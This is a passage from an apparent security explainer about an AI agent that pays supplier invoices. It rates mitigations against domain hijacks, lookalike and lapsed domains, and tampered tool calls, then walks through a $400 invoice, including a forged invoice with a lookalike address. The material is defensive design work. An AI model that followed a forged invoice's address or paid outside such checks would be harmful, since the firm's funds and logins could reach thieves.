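| Narrow permissions | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Certificate check | Does not help | Does not help | Reduces | Reduces | Does not help |
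| DNSSEC | Does not help | Does not help | Reduces | Reduces | Does not help |
| Agent Name Service, with log check | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Does not help |
| Tool calls signed by the provider | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Stops |

A hash does better against a hijack than against a lookalike domain. The firm already has the hash of the file a hijacker must replace, so it can detect the swap. But a lookalike can fool the person who approves the file in the first place.

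Most of the "reduces" entries in the second column are due to lapsed domain names. A list or a supplier file keeps out names that a model invents, but it may still contain the domain of a supplier that closed last year. If someone else now owns that domain, a password manager could send them the old password for the supplier's site, whereas a passkey for the old site would be useless to them.

DNSSEC can help against some hijacked routes. Its signatures would have exposed the false DNS answers in the MyEtherWallet case, but it doesn't help when a false route diverts only the traffic to the website. Filters that drop false routes would also help, but the networks have to run them.

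A dishonest relay can change any tool call, so checks on particular actions only limit what it can do. The bank account rule stops the relay from paying a stranger but not from paying the wrong regular supplier. Having the provider sign each call would stop altered calls altogether, once providers offer it.

### The invoice again

Suppose the printing firm's harness has most of these checks. An invoice for $400 arrives from the paper supplier.

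1. The model reads the PDF and reports the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The harness finds the supplier in the firm's file and ignores the web address on the invoice.
2. The harness opens pay.example.com from the file. If the certificate check fails or the site redirects to an unlisted domain, the task stops and the model can't look for another way to pay.
3. The browser signs in with a stored password that the model never receives. The model finds the invoice on the supplier's site and checks the amount.
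4. The harness compares the account number on the page with the one in the file. If they match and the amount is under $500, it sends a bank transfer to the recorded account.
5. If anything differs, an employee phones the supplier at the recorded number.

If an invoice is genuine, nobody has to do anything. If it is forged and gives a lookalike address, the agent won't find the invoice number on the real supplier's site, so the employee has to call the supplier. If the supplier is new, the agent has no record to compare the invoice with, and the employee has to find the company's phone number somewhere other than the invoice.

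Suppose a thief has hijacked pay.example.com and has a valid certificate. The agent opens the false page and the browser fills in the firm's password. If the page shows the thief's account number, the harness stops the $400 payment. If the page copies the real number, the money goes to the real supplier and pays a bill the firm owes. In both cases the thief has the firm's login, so the firm needs a new password.

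The result is worse if the supplier accepts only cards, because the agent has to enter a card number on the false page and the harness has no account number to compare. A single-use card number capped at $400 would limit the loss to this invoice, but nothing on the firm's side would have prevented the theft.
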